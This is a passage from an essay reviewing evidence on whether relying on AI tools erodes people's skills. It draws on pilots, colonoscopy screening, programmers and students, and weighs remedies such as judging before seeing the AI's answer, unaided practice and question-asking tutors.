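Most of these experiments measure how much people learn in a short time, not whether they lose a skill they already had. The puzzle solvers improved in every group, and the programmers were new to the library. Fractions are a partial exception, because adults have already learned them at school, but 15 minutes is too short a time to forget them. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

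The results are also mixed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that the OECD's review of AI in education found several studies in which people did better with AI and then no better, or sometimes worse, without it. Trattner mentions a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped at the time and people showed no loss afterwards. The Minnesota law students even wrote better memos after working with AI. Trattner also cites a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students, which estimated that adopting AI raised homework marks and lowered closed-book exam marks. It covers a much longer period than the experiments, but the students weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

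Cash and colleagues expect people to lose, or fail to acquire, the particular skills they hand over entirely. They are less worried about basic abilities such as attention and working memory, which hardly change even when people train them deliberately. On this view, a radiologist who leaves tumour detection to AI might get worse at it while keeping these basic abilities.

Airline pilots are a better guide to established skill, because they learn to fly by hand before automation does most of the flying for them. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that pilots mostly kept the physical skill of controlling the plane, and that the decline was mainly in their mental skills. If this holds in other jobs, people who work with AI could lose skill, because AI mainly takes over mental work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor still steers the camera herself, but she may rely on the software for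 some of the noticing. The comparison is limited because a pilot who lets the autopilot fly for hours practises much less than a doctor who watches every second of the video.

### What might protect skill

Researchers have proposed several ways for people to keep their skill while using AI. The table lists the likely effects of each on the work itself. Nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Remedy | Speed | Accuracy with AI | Who pays |
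|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Slower, because the person does the whole task every time | Probably as good or better, since her opinion is independent | The employer, through fewer cases per hour |
| Regular work with the AI off | Slower on those days if the AI saves time | Lower on those days if the AI helps | Patients or clients, or the training budget if staff practise on old cases |
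| AI as second reader | No time saved on the first reading, and extra time for alerts | Higher, if she still reads carefully | The employer, which gives up the saving from letting the AI read first |
| Tools that ask instead of answer | Usually slower for each task | Uncertain, because she gets no ready answer when she is stuck | The trainee's department, which waits longer for her work |
| Extended cognitive hygiene | Depends on the person's habits | Depends on whether the habits include checking | The worker, often in her own time |

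The best evidence is for tools that ask questions instead of giving answers. Bastani's tutor prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused, but the students who used it did no better than those without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that, so far, such tools can prevent losses but haven't been shown to beat working without AI. That may be a reason for a school to leave the AI out, but an employer that wants the AI's help anyway still benefits from avoiding the loss. The evidence also comes from students learning something new, so it doesn't show that a tutor would help an experienced doctor keep her skill at spotting polyps.

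Liu and colleagues doubt that tools like this can solve the problem, because a user who wants an answer can always find a chatbot that will give one. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out in *Brainrot* (2026) that AI companies have no obvious economic incentive to encourage people to use their products less. An employer could still choose which tools its trainees have at work.

Judging first and using AI as a second reader both keep the person practising the whole task. The German screening programme combines them by showing alerts only after the person has done a reading without the software's marks. This probably preserves skill better than starting from the marks, but no trial has tested it. Trattner's proposed experiment with fact-checkers would include a delayed test on new claims without AI. Until someone runs it, the case for both remedies rests on the general finding that people learn and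 keep skills through practice. A second reader could also weaken that practice if the first reader relaxes, expecting the AI to catch her mistakes.

Regular work with the AI off is the most direct remedy, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes periodic checks of clinicians working without it. This remedy is also untested. Cash and colleagues list as open questions whether refresher training would maintain skills and how often people would need it. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas, so frequent unaided work may not be enough, at least if the decline is in attention.

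Switching the software off one day in ten also means that doctors miss some adenomas they would otherwise have found. At the American veterans' hospitals, software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by roughly 4 points. With a gain of that size, about 4 patients in every 1,000 would go home with an undetected adenoma because the software was off. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations with known results, as pilots practise in simulators. An hour a month for 20 doctors comes to 240 hours a year, or about six working weeks for one person. The hospital would also learn how well each doctor does without the software.

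Telling people to work without AI may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers in the group without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had clearer warnings, about a quarter still did. The programmers were anonymous online workers, and doctors might be more conscientious. But an employer that relies on unaided practice would do better to switch the software off than to ask people to ignore it.

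### Extended cognitive hygiene

Clark proposes that people take more care over what they let into their thinking. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his idea of extended cognitive hygiene as a set of critical practices that make sure handing over thinking adds to people's minds instead of degrading them. For example, a lawyer might outline an argument before she opens the chatbot, and ask it to explain any step she couldn't defend on her own. Clark can recommend this without giving up the extended mind thesis, since people also look after the parts of their minds that are in their heads.

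The idea is sensible, but it is an aim rather than a particular method, so no experiment could test it as a whole. The hint-seekers and the programmers who asked about concepts practised something like it and did well, though perhaps for other reasons. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) offer more definite rules for medical trainees. They sort tasks into those AI can do for trainees, those trainees should do with its help, and those trainees should learn only from human experts. The researchers have no data yet on whether this works.

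Good hygiene requires people to notice when they are learning too little, and beginners are bad at this. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students, at least 95% of whom overestimated how well they had examined virtual patients. AI may make this worse, since *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes experiments in which people overestimated their performance on logic problems solved with ChatGPT. Shen and Tamkin's results are a little more encouraging, because the programmers with AI reported learning less than the others did, so they were at least partly aware of the problem.

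Hygiene also puts the burden on the individual. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior software developers told interviewers that they learned less deeply with AI, and that their main defence was their own effort. A junior developer who takes an extra hour to understand the AI's code may look slow beside a colleague who doesn't. Hospitals install sinks and check whether people use them, rather than leaving handwashing to each doctor's conscience. An employer that wants its staff to think for themselves could similarly set aside time for it and test the results.

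Many employers will be reluctant to have staff practise without AI, because they would pay for it now and might never benefit. A law firm that has its trainees draft without AI for a year bills fewer hours, and a rival can then hire those trainees. If every firm reasons this way, none will train people who can check what the AI writes, though all will need them. A professional body could change this by requiring some unaided practice from everyone who wants to keep a licence, much as aviation regulators require airline pilots to have made recent take-offs and landings. Firms would still bear the cost, but none would lose business to a competitor that had skipped the training.
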